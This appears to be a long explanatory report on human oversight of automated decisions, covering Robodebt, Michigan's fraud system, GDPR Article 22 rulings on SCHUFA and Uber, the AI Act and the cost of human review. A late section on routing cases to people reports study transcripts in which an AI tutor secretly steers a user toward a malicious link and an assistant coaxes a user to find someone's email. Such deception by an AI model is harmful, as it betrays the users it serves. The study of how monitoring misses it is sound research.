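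None of this requires a person in each case, and setting the threshold once is fairer than leaving the trade-off to each reviewer. If one investigator would rather miss ten frauds than accuse one honest claimant, and her colleague has the opposite preference, two claimants with identical files can get different results.

But a threshold can't anticipate every circumstance. The royal commission also wanted staff to consider each debtor's situation before starting recovery, and to respond proportionately to hardship. Some trade-offs should be decided by the person affected. For example, a patient should decide whether a few more months of life are worth a treatment's side effects, however accurately the AI can estimate the time gained.

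### Who answers for the result

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with software from Workday, and every one of them rejected him. Workday argues that employers make the decisions and its software only evaluates qualifications. In June 2026 a federal judge allowed his claims against the company to go ahead. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) compares this case with one from 2024, in which Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a grieving passenger about a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own statements, and a tribunal rejected the argument. Both companies attributed the decision to another party.

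Software can't pay compensation or be fired. If nobody is held responsible for its mistakes, the person harmed has to bear the loss alone, and the organisation has less reason to prevent further mistakes.

Answering for a decision also means giving reasons for it. Robodebt's letters didn't explain the basis of the debts, so people couldn't tell whether a debt was wrong or unlawful (University of Technology Sydney, 2023). Michigan's auditor concluded that the state's unemployment agency needed to better explain to people why it was accusing them of fraud (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016).

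Human officials often give poor reasons for their decisions, so having a person decide does not guarantee proper ones. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many of them doubted that risk scores predicted behaviour well, but still preferred to use them because the scores made a decision less risky for the person taking it, which is a reason a judge is unlikely to give in a ruling.

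Decisions made by software that applies written rules can be easier to explain than those of many officials. If Robodebt's letters had included the sentence "we divided your yearly income equally among 26 fortnights", any recipient who had worked for only part of the year would have seen the fault. Decisions made by systems that learn from past cases are harder to explain, because a list of the factors that raised a score doesn't show why they should count against a particular claimant.

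The case for keeping a person responsible rests on someone having to defend the reason for a decision, change the decision if the reason fails, and face consequences for refusing, rather than on people being better at explaining. Even this accountability is hard to achieve afterwards. The NACC found that two of the six people referred to it over Robodebt had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one of them by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains that it referred neither to prosecutors because there wasn't enough admissible evidence. An office that wants somebody to be answerable should name that person before the system starts and keep a record of what they approved and knew.

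### Blame without control

The person named as responsible may be the wrong one. Suppose the investigator has to clear 200 flags in an eight-hour day, which gives her 2.4 minutes for each. She has no time to phone a claimant and no say over the threshold, but her name goes on every decision. If a newspaper finds an innocent family left without money for food, her manager can truthfully say that a trained investigator approved the case.

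The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the reviewer takes the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Montgomery notes that the records will show the reviewer's approval as a human decision without showing whether she could realistically have refused.

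Ben Green takes the criticism further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect, and that requiring it anyway makes things worse. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by saying a person will catch its mistakes, and so avoid the question of whether to use it at all. He would make the agency justify the algorithm first, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and put both to public review.

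Much of the evidence on overrides and on biased recommendations supports Green's doubts about reviewers. An office can still have reason to keep them, since even a weak check can catch some errors. But it shouldn't count a reviewer as a safeguard until it has tested which errors she catches, and whoever chose the system and set her workload should remain accountable for decisions she signs.

### Deference and the duty to judge

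Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a professional who defers to a machine can wrong the person affected in a way that error rates don't measure. In their example, software labels a lung nodule benign. The radiologist sees its irregular edges and knows that the patient has smoked heavily, both recognised warning signs, but discharges him because the software is usually right.

The edges and the smoking are what they call first-order reasons, which bear directly on how to treat this patient. The software's track record is a second-order reason, a reason to trust its answer. They hold that anyone making a grave decision has a duty to justify it to the person affected with first-order reasons, and that trust in the system is not enough, because the human is in the loop to exercise moral judgment. They suggest that an error a person makes by deferring to the software is more troubling than the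 same error by a machine that had openly been given the decision.

They accept that deferring to a system is sometimes rational, particularly when it reliably does much better than people on tasks people can't check. But the radiologist may not know whether her software is such a system. If it has already taken the nodule's edges and the patient's smoking into account, and is right about 99% of nodules like this one, her contrary reading is weak evidence. Most patients would presumably prefer the right diagnosis to a doctor's own reasoning.

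In one experiment, 28 pathology experts made a total of 560 estimates with AI help. They gave up their own assessment for the AI's 67 times, which made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. A rule against ever deferring to the AI would have prevented the 38 bad switches but also the 29 good ones.

Jovchevski and colleagues' argument is strongest against an organisation that appoints a reviewer to exercise judgment and then makes sure she agrees with the machine. Patients and claimants believe that someone has considered their case when nobody has. The organisation can give her the time and authority to judge, or it can admit that the machine decides. Jovchevski and colleagues give a good reason not to pretend that a person is deciding, but they don't establish that every decision needs a reviewer.

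### Being heard

A form covers only what its designers thought of. A claimant whose brother repaid a loan may find no box for it, and the system is limited to the questions on the form. Of the fraud findings Michigan had reversed by May 2017 in cases with staff involvement, about 1,000 (15%) changed after the agency managed to contact the claimant and learned something new.

Being heard can matter even when it doesn't change the decision. If a claimant explains herself to someone who has the power to decide differently and still loses, she has at least had her account considered.

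An appeal can give people a hearing without a review of every case. Most people who get what they asked for don't want a hearing, and an office that hears only those who object can give each of them more time. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that appeals upheld only 8% of the system's fraud findings.

But people appealed only about 7% of the fraud findings from the MiDAS period. Appeals settled 4,955 findings, while 62,784 went unchallenged. The state auditor found that the agency's notices were so inadequate that people couldn't appeal in time. An appeal system can therefore correct nearly every case that reaches it and still leave most of the errors in place.

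Under Robodebt, a claimant could win at the tribunal while the department went on using the same formula on everyone else. The royal commission recommended that the department identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials' attention, and that the body replacing the tribunal publish those with wider implications. It also recommended that the agency not pursue a debt while the person is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows it to. Without such a pause, someone could borrow money to pay a debt and then win the appeal months later.

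A chatbot might do some of the listening. It can ask open questions, as the AI did in Zeltzer's study of online medical visits, and it could easily collect the brother's letter. That may be enough if a hearing is only a way to gather facts, but not if the claimant is owed the attention of someone who understands what losing the money would mean to her. People will reasonably disagree about whether an applicant for a parking permit is owed that attention, but much less about whether a defendant facing prison is.

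### When every case needs a person

An appeal comes too late if the harm can't be undone. A defendant doesn't get back the weeks he spent in jail, and a patient may miss the period in which treatment would have worked. An appeal also doesn't help people who don't know there is anything to challenge, such as a customer who is never told that a bank's system passed her over for a higher credit limit.

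| Reason | Does it require a person in every case? | What it requires at a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated errors | No | Someone who monitors results and can stop the system |
| Conflicting goods | Only if the choice depends on individual circumstances or belongs to the person affected | Someone with authority to set and revise the threshold |
| Answering for the result | No | A named person with real control, and reasons that others can check |
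| Being heard | Yes, before a decision against someone that an appeal couldn't put right in time | An appeal that people know about, can use and can win |

The person responsible for the system may benefit from keeping it running, so she needs outside scrutiny too. The Robodebt royal commission proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since Robodebt protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper structural causes of such schemes.

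Only people facing a harmful decision need to be heard before it is made, which limits the staff time required. If the benefits office spent half an hour talking to each of its 670 flagged claimants before stopping any payments, it would need 335 hours, or about nine weeks of one employee's time. Talking to all 10,000 would take 5,000 hours. The Associated Press reports that Michigan now bars its agency from finding fraud without human verification, but an investigator could verify a finding by checking the arithmetic without speaking to the claimant.

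## What the law requires before a machine decides alone

Michigan's ban on unverified fraud findings binds one agency, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers almost every organisation that uses personal data to make decisions about people. Its Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In December 2023 the EU's highest court interpreted this right as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains.

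### Five questions, in order

An organisation has to ask whether it is making a decision, whether the effect is significant, whether a person was meaningfully involved, whether an exception applies, and which safeguards it then owes. Article 22 doesn't apply if there is no decision, no significant effect, or a meaningful human review, but the rest of data protection law still does. The first three questions also arise under British law, so the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 helps answer them.

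If the benefits office automatically stopped payment on each of its 670 flags, each stop would clearly be a decision. Software that only scores or sorts people is harder to classify. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the ICO's draft counts an outcome as a decision if it follows some analysis or consideration and may affect what someone does next or engage a person's rights. The draft excludes systems that merely apply a rule people have already set. An office should be wary of relying on that exclusion, because Robodebt and Michigan's program also followed written rules but used them to estimate what individuals had earned.

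Losing a benefit changes what a claimant is legally entitled to, so the effect is significant. Effects that aren't legal have to be about as serious to count. The GDPR's preamble gives the example of an automatic refusal of an online credit application. How serious a decision is can depend on the person. A frozen bank account may hardly matter to a customer with savings elsewhere, but it could leave another unable to pay the rent. The ICO's draft encourages organisations to give everyone the safeguards unless they can confidently tell who would be seriously affected and who wouldn't.

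Human involvement must be meaningful, as defined earlier, and come before the decision takes effect. The ICO's draft says that designing the system doesn't count, because the design is finished before any real case arises. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), argued in a March 2025 draft that reviewers must also use their authority to overrule the algorithm when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

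How often a reviewer agrees with the system depends partly on how often the system is right, so her agreement rate alone doesn't show whether she is rubber-stamping its flags. If the office's investigator confirmed 650 of the 670 flags, a regulator would have good reason to suspect rubber-stamping, since only about 180 are right. But if 97% of the flags were right, a careful reviewer might confirm just as many. Her notes on what she examined would be better evidence.

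If nobody examined the case, the office needs one of Article 22's three exceptions. The decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law must authorise it, or the person must have explicitly consented. The benefits office would most likely rely on a national law, and the GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a purpose such a law may cover. Consent is a poor basis because a claimant who needs the money can hardly refuse. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, also require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

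If the office relies on the exception for contract or consent, the claimant must be able to have a person intervene, put her side of the case and contest the decision. If it relies on a law that authorises automation, that law must provide suitable safeguards. The office also has to tell people that it automates the decision, and give them meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences. PPC Land reports that in a survey the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention.

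### When the score is the decision

A company can fall under Article 22 even if it never approves or rejects anyone. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score for how likely a person is to repay. After a lender refused a loan to an applicant known in the court papers as OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA for details of the score and eventually took the regional data protection authority to court. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether that was right, and the CJEU gave its judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21) on 7 December 2023.

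The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. TLT's *Schufa case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains that scoring counted as a decision because the term is broad, was solely automated because SCHUFA calculated the probability by profiling, and had a significant effect because a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

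The CJEU read the law this way to avoid leaving a gap between the two companies. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that treating the score as mere preparation would risk "circumventing Article 22". The bank could say that it had made the decision, but it usually wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The agency would know, but it wouldn't have to explain the score to the applicant because it hadn't made the decision.

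Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on Shufa* describes the ruling too narrowly, as covering customers who decide solely on the score. A bank can draw strongly on a score even if it also checks an applicant's income. The CJEU didn't say how strong that reliance must be. One lender might refuse 98% of applicants below a certain score, while another phones every applicant in that range and approves half. The score would probably count as a decision at the first lender but only as advice at the second. A company that sells scores in the EU therefore has to find out how its customers use them.

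The ruling still allows credit scoring when a lender weighs the score as one piece of evidence among several. An agency can also rely on an exception, but the CJEU left it to the German court to determine whether national law provided a valid one. Courts and regulators have continued to challenge automated credit scoring. PPC Land lists an Austrian decision against it in September 2025, a German court's order in November 2025 that SCHUFA explain individual scores, and a Berlin ruling in August 2026 against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

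### The fine on Uber

Uber itself ran the software that suspended its drivers, with no intermediary. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch regulator, the AP, took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* dates the AP's decision to 17 August 2026. The fine was €824,990,000, the second largest under the GDPR.

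The AP's findings cover 2018 to 2022. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, for instance because they seemed to have taken needless detours or accepted trips they didn't intend to complete. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, and the AP found that it permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) gives the legal reasoning, which is that no person took part in these decisions and that they significantly affected the drivers, who couldn't earn through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The AP also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automation. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

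Uber disputes part of this account. It told Sterling that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. PPC Land notes that the AP has not published its own count.

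Even if Uber proved that a person had approved every permanent deactivation, the temporary suspensions would remain, and the AP considers those unlawful too. To defend them, Uber would need to show that a short suspension isn't serious enough to fall under Article 22, that a person was involved in time, or that an exception applied. Letting drivers dispute a suspension later doesn't by itself answer the objection of Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, that a person should have looked at these decisions first. The best argument for automatic suspension is speed, because a company will want to block a driver who is defrauding passengers before an employee can read the file. But urgency is not one of Article 22's three exceptions, so the company would still have to fit the suspension within one of them.

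Uber has appealed, and on 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, reported that the courts had not made a final decision. The fine could well shrink or disappear. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were still contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then. The AP set Uber's fine at about 1.85% of the company's 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion, under a cap of 4%.

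Even if the decision stands in full, Uber can still score its drivers and remove them from the platform. It can also let software flag a suspicious trip, as long as someone with the power to block the removal reviews the case before the driver loses access.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and making clear that a company may automate a decision even if a person could have made it. EDRi, a digital rights group that opposed the plan, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states dropped the change. In August 2026 PPC Land still described the text as unsettled. Until an amendment takes effect, organisations must follow the existing article.

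### Britain since February 2026

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that these took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. According to Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*, the government calls this a "more permissive framework". An organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions for every significant automated decision. It needs an ordinary lawful basis for using the data, such as its own legitimate interests, and must provide the safeguards.

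In Britain, someone affected by a decision that software makes alone must get information about it and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A British lender can therefore refuse a loan by software alone and involve an employee only if the customer objects, while a German lender would first need a legal exception that allows the automated refusal.

The old restrictions still largely apply to special category data, which means sensitive information such as health, ethnicity or religion. Inside Privacy explains that an organisation needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and in the second case the decision must also be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A British benefits office therefore has much more freedom to automate a decision based on payslips than one based on medical records. No organisation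 can rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a set of purposes that the 2025 act approves in advance, to justify automated decisions.

The ICO published its draft guidance on these rules on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), a draft dated May, weighs the costs and benefits of the change. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is still dated March and labelled a draft, and it says the previous version will be withdrawn once the new one is final. An organisation should check for a final text before relying on any detail of the guidance, but the articles themselves have been binding since February.

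On the same day in March, the ICO published its recruitment findings, including the one described earlier that employers often don't realise their tools are making decisions. This mistake does more damage under the new rules than under the old ones, because most of an applicant's protection now consists of being told about automated decisions and being able to object to them. An employer that doesn't think it is automating decisions won't tell applicants about them or offer a way to object.

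Inside Privacy reports that the ICO wants employers to tell candidates when they use automation, how accurate the tool is and roughly how it works. The ICO doesn't consider a link to the vendor's privacy policy enough, but it accepts that too much detail could help candidates game the system. It also found that some employers followed good practice by showing hiring managers only job-relevant information or by offering a phone interview to disabled applicants who couldn't use the automated test.

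### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, regulates the systems themselves, including those that only make recommendations. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and exam scoring as examples, and a system that decides who keeps a state benefit would probably count too.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the text current as of 27 July 2026, requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

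Laws rarely name a psychological bias, and it isn't obvious how anyone would enforce the provision. A regulator can check whether a screen has an override button far more easily than whether the person using it is aware of her own bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises the article for placing this duty on the developer, when much of the bias comes from the work setting. Even if the developer included a clear warning, the benefits office could still give its investigator 2.4 minutes per file. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article guarantees that the oversight will catch errors.

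Article 14 also doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. A bank could use a credit-scoring system that meets every requirement of the article and still break Article 22 of the GDPR by letting the system refuse loans alone. The AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

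None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, sets these dates:

| System | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and education | 2 December 2027 |
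| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems meant for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirmed these dates on 20 November and warned companies not to plan on another delay, since the new dates are fixed and don't depend on the standards being finished. The rule in the last row of the table leaves a large gap. If an employer starts using a hiring tool in November 2027 and its design never changes significantly, the high-risk duties may never apply to it, although the GDPR applies throughout.

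The July regulation made two smaller changes that affect reviewers. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must still take measures to support that knowledge. Organisations that use high-risk systems may now process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which previously only the developers of such systems could do. This makes it easier for an employer to check whether its tool treats ethnic groups differently.

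### The United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, so a company can usually let software decide alone unless the result breaks another law. In employment, that is most often discrimination law. On 22 June 2026, a federal judge allowed Derek Mobley to pursue claims against Workday under California's civil rights law and the Americans with Disabilities Act. Montgomery reports that one allegation concerns proxies for disability, such as gaps in work history. The judge had earlier allowed the claim that a vendor can share liability when an employer hands part of its hiring to the vendor's tools.

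The ruling weakens the defence that a vendor only produces scores, much as the SCHUFA ruling did in Europe, but Mobley still has to prove that Workday discriminated. Workday will be liable only if its tools treated applicants unlawfully, whereas SCHUFA's scoring needed a legal justification even if every score was fair.

Some states and cities go further. New York City has enforced a law since July 2023 that requires employers using automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell workers and applicants when they use it. Neither law requires a person to make the decision.

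Since 1 January 2025, California has let health insurers refuse, delay or change treatment on the ground that it isn't medically necessary only if a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional makes the decision. The rule covers only decisions that go against the patient, so an insurer can still use software to approve care quickly. Colorado passed a law in 2021 against unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms, but didn't require a person to make the decisions.

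California's privacy regulator has come closest to the European model. From 1 January 2027, rules it adopted in September 2025 will require businesses to notify people before using software in place of human judgement for significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. People will generally be able to opt out, unless the business offers an appeal to someone who can overturn the result. The rules don't apply if a person who understands the software's output considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

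### The 900 rejected applicants

The employer described earlier had 1,000 applicants for ten jobs, and its software rejected 900 of them before anyone read their applications. Whether that was lawful depends heavily on where the employer was hiring. The table shows the law in December 2026.

| Place | Can software reject the 900 alone? | What the employer owes them |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Only under an exception | Information, a person who can intervene, and a way to contest the result |
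| UK | Yes, with tighter conditions for sensitive data | Much the same safeguards as in the EU |
| New York City | Yes, if the tool has had a bias audit in the past year | Notice that it uses the tool |
| Illinois | Yes, unless the effect is discriminatory | Notice that it uses AI |

In the EU, the employer would probably argue that automatic rejection was necessary to enter into contracts with the people it hired. That argument is weak for 1,000 applications, which a recruiter could review in 50 hours at three minutes each, but it would be much stronger for 100,000.

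If a recruiter properly considers the 900 applicants before the rejections go out, and can overturn any of them, the European and British rules on solely automated decisions no longer apply. Discrimination law still applies in all four places, because an applicant rejected for her disability has a claim whether a person or a program made the decision.

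## Choosing which cases a person should review

Some cases should go to a person regardless of the statistics, because the law requires it or because someone is owed a hearing before they suffer a harm that no appeal can undo. An organisation has to choose which of the other cases to review, because reviewing everything takes time and gives reviewers more chances to overrule a system that was right.

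### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an insurer's software approves or refuses claims for water damage. A wrong decision costs the insurer and its customers 2,000 euros on average, and having an employee review a claim costs 15 euros. Reviewing a claim pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of right outputs she makes wrong. *L* is the cost of a wrong decision, and *c* is the cost of a review. The first term is the expected saving from correcting an error, and the second is the expected loss from introducing one.

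If she corrects 60% of errors and spoils 2% of right outputs, reviewing a claim with a 10% chance of being wrong saves 120 euros and loses 36, a net gain of 84 euros for a 15-euro review. For a claim with a 2% chance of being wrong, she would save 24 euros and lose 39, so the review would do harm even if it were free. The break-even point comes from solving for *p*:

*p* > (*c*/*L* + *f*) ÷ (*d* + *f*) = (0.0075 + 0.02) ÷ 0.62 ≈ 4.4%

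Most of that 4.4% comes from the reviewer's own mistakes and not from her pay, as the thresholds for other costs show.

| Cost of a wrong decision | Threshold if she spoils 2% of right outputs | Threshold if she spoils 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 euros | 15.3% | 13.2% |
| 2,000 euros | 4.4% | 2.1% |
| 20,000 euros | 3.3% | 1.0% |

A grave decision does not always warrant a human check, though people often assume it does. If a wrong decision would do ten times as much harm, the threshold for review falls only from 4.4% to 3.3%, because the reviewer's mistakes would do ten times as much harm too. For the gravest decisions, an organisation gains more from having careful reviewers than from reviewing more cases.

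Real reviewers may spoil far more than 2% of the system's right answers. The reviewer who judged 200 old benefits claims corrected 21 of the system's 40 errors but changed 16 of its 160 right answers to wrong ones, which makes *d* 52.5% and *f* 10%. Even if she worked for nothing, her review would be worthwhile only where the chance of an error was above 16%.

The rule assumes that *d* and *f* are the same for every case, although a claim that misleads the software may well mislead the reviewer too. It also assumes that an error stands unless the reviewer corrects it, and that someone can estimate the harm in money. The insurer can learn *d* and *f* only by testing its reviewers. *p* has to describe the kind of case in question, since an average over all claims would hide the doubtful ones.

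The formula also assumes that wrong refusals and wrong payments cost the same, which they rarely do. When the costs differ, the first *L* becomes the cost of the error the system may have made, and the second *L* the cost of the error the reviewer might introduce. If a wrong refusal costs 2,000 euros and a wrong payment costs 500, reviewing a refusal pays when the chance of error is above 2.1%, and reviewing an approval pays only when it is above 16%. This supports the common practice of having people check refusals and letting the software approve.

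### Sorting cases without a formula

Few organisations can put a number on every term, but they can sort cases by features that push the numbers up or down.

| Feature | Effect on the rule | Example from the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Raises *L* | Stopping a claimant's whole income, not a one-off payment |
| Hard to reverse | Raises *L* | A stopped payment that leads to an eviction |
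| High volume | Raises the total cost of review | 10,000 routine renewals in one month |
| Novelty | Raises *p* and makes it harder to estimate | The first claims under a new rule |
| Easy to check | Lowers *c* and *f*, and raises *d* | Comparing a date of birth with a passport |

An error counts as reversible only if people actually get it reversed. People could appeal Michigan's fraud findings, but hardly anyone did. The office should therefore base *L* on what usually happens after a mistake.

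A large caseload limits the share of cases a person can review, but it can also make a few reviews more valuable. With 10,000 renewals and time to read 500, the office should read those with the largest expected gain per minute, which may mean skipping some that pass the rule. If one formula decides all 10,000, though, a mistake in it will show up in the first few files anyone reads. Reviewing 20 files before any letters go out could prevent thousands of errors, so those reviews are worth much more than their effect on the 20 claimants.

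At the benefits office, most flags are wrong and almost every unflagged claim is honest. The investigator should therefore review every flagged claim before the office stops a payment, and leave nearly all the others alone, almost regardless of how the office weighs mistakes against review time.

### Routing by confidence

When the output doesn't divide the cases so neatly, the obvious estimate of *p* is the system's own confidence. The organisation sets a threshold, lets the system decide the cases above it, and sends the rest to a person. With the insurer's original figures, the threshold would be about 95.6% if the system is well calibrated.

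Confidence scores can help choose which cases a person should review only if they are higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this, because a calibrated system can give every case the same confidence.

*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternatives. A system can send a person the cases that look unlike those it learned from, or developers can train a separate model to decide who should handle each case. Systems trained to pass cases to people are called learning-to-defer systems. Some also predict how likely the person is to be wrong, which matters because the person may be even more likely than the system to get a doubtful case wrong. If the system has a 60% chance of being right and the reviewer 50%, sending her the case makes a mistake more likely.

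This happened often in a test reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 1,886 questions, ranging from graduate-level science and long stories to transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini, a small model, answered each question 20 times, and several of 420 online participants answered it too. The researchers dropped one set of questions that was too easy for the AI, used 40% of the rest to choose confidence thresholds, and tested the routing on the remaining 952.

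The AI alone answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing method got 69.3%, about four more correct answers in 952 than the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy. The actual routing achieved almost none of that gain. The questions on which the AI was least confident were mostly hard for people too. On 122 of them, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and a person working alone was right 28.4% of the time.

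Confidence also failed to separate right answers from wrong ones where human reviewers had the most to contribute. Across the general benchmark, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 81% of the time. In the transcripts about deception, this was true only about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Recalibrating the percentages can't fix this, because in those transcripts they contain no information about which answers are wrong.

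The type of question may be a better guide than confidence to which cases a person should review. In one set of transcripts, people noticed when an assistant was coaxing a user to find a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links. In a set of factual questions, the 12 that only the people got right each needed a single lookup. Xu and colleagues found these patterns by reading the questions afterwards, so the patterns still need to be tested on new questions. The participants were laypeople, and specialists might have corrected the AI on more of the science questions.

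When the AI decides which parts of a question need a person, it can also leave out an important part. Xu and colleagues had the model split each question into smaller ones and pass those it was unsure about to human participants. In one transcript, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split the case into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and cats. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so no participant had a chance to point it out.

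### How routing changes the reviewer's work

Routing also changes the mix of cases a reviewer sees, which can change how well she judges them. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, using a system trained on images of which 3.2% showed a collapsed lung. When the system deferred about 10% of all the X-rays, these included between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

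They then asked 226 online participants to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. When half the pictures were smooth, participants classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When 90% were smooth, they classified only 62% correctly, although the pictures came from the same pool. Participants also did worse on the galaxies that were not smooth when those were the more common type. The researchers suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers.

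Earlier research on airport screening and mammography found the opposite problem, in which people miss whatever is rare. Either way, an office can't assume that the *d* and *f* it measured on an even mix of cases will hold for the mix its software sends. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven, which would take almost no effort, though they didn't test the warning.

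### Showing several possible answers

A system can give a short list of possible answers instead of one answer and a percentage. The most rigorous way to do this is conformal prediction, which has three steps.

1. Take a few hundred past cases with known answers and record how much probability the model gave the right answer in each.
2. Find the cut-off that the right answer reached in, say, 90% of those cases.
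3. For each new case, list every answer whose probability reaches the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 15% and the benefits office wants to know why a claimant's balance rose. If the model gives "wages" 92%, the list has one entry. If it gives "wages" 45%, "loan" 35% and "gift" 16%, the list has three, and the investigator can take the longer list as a sign of greater uncertainty. With a small correction for the number of past cases, the list will include the right answer at least 90% of the time, as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. This is an average over all cases, so the list could include the right answer 97% of the time for employees but only 60% of the time for the self-employed.

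In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues randomly gave participants no help, the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal list of varying length. Participants identified objects in awkward photographs, named the emotion in online comments, and classified names in sentences. Both kinds of list included the right answer about equally often, but people were more accurate on all three tasks with the varying lists than with the three-answer lists. The lists didn't always make them faster.

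*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that, unlike calibrated probabilities, a conformal set doesn't show a reviewer which of its answers is more credible. In the example above, the investigator would see "wages, loan, gift" without learning that the model assigned wages almost three times the probability of a gift.

Some designs go further and let people choose only from the list. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) found that this may help people do better than either they or the AI would alone, but the only test was a simple game about fighting wildfires. Such a limit would be hard to defend in decisions about people. If the money came from selling a car and that wasn't among the three listed answers, an investigator limited to those answers would have to record something false.

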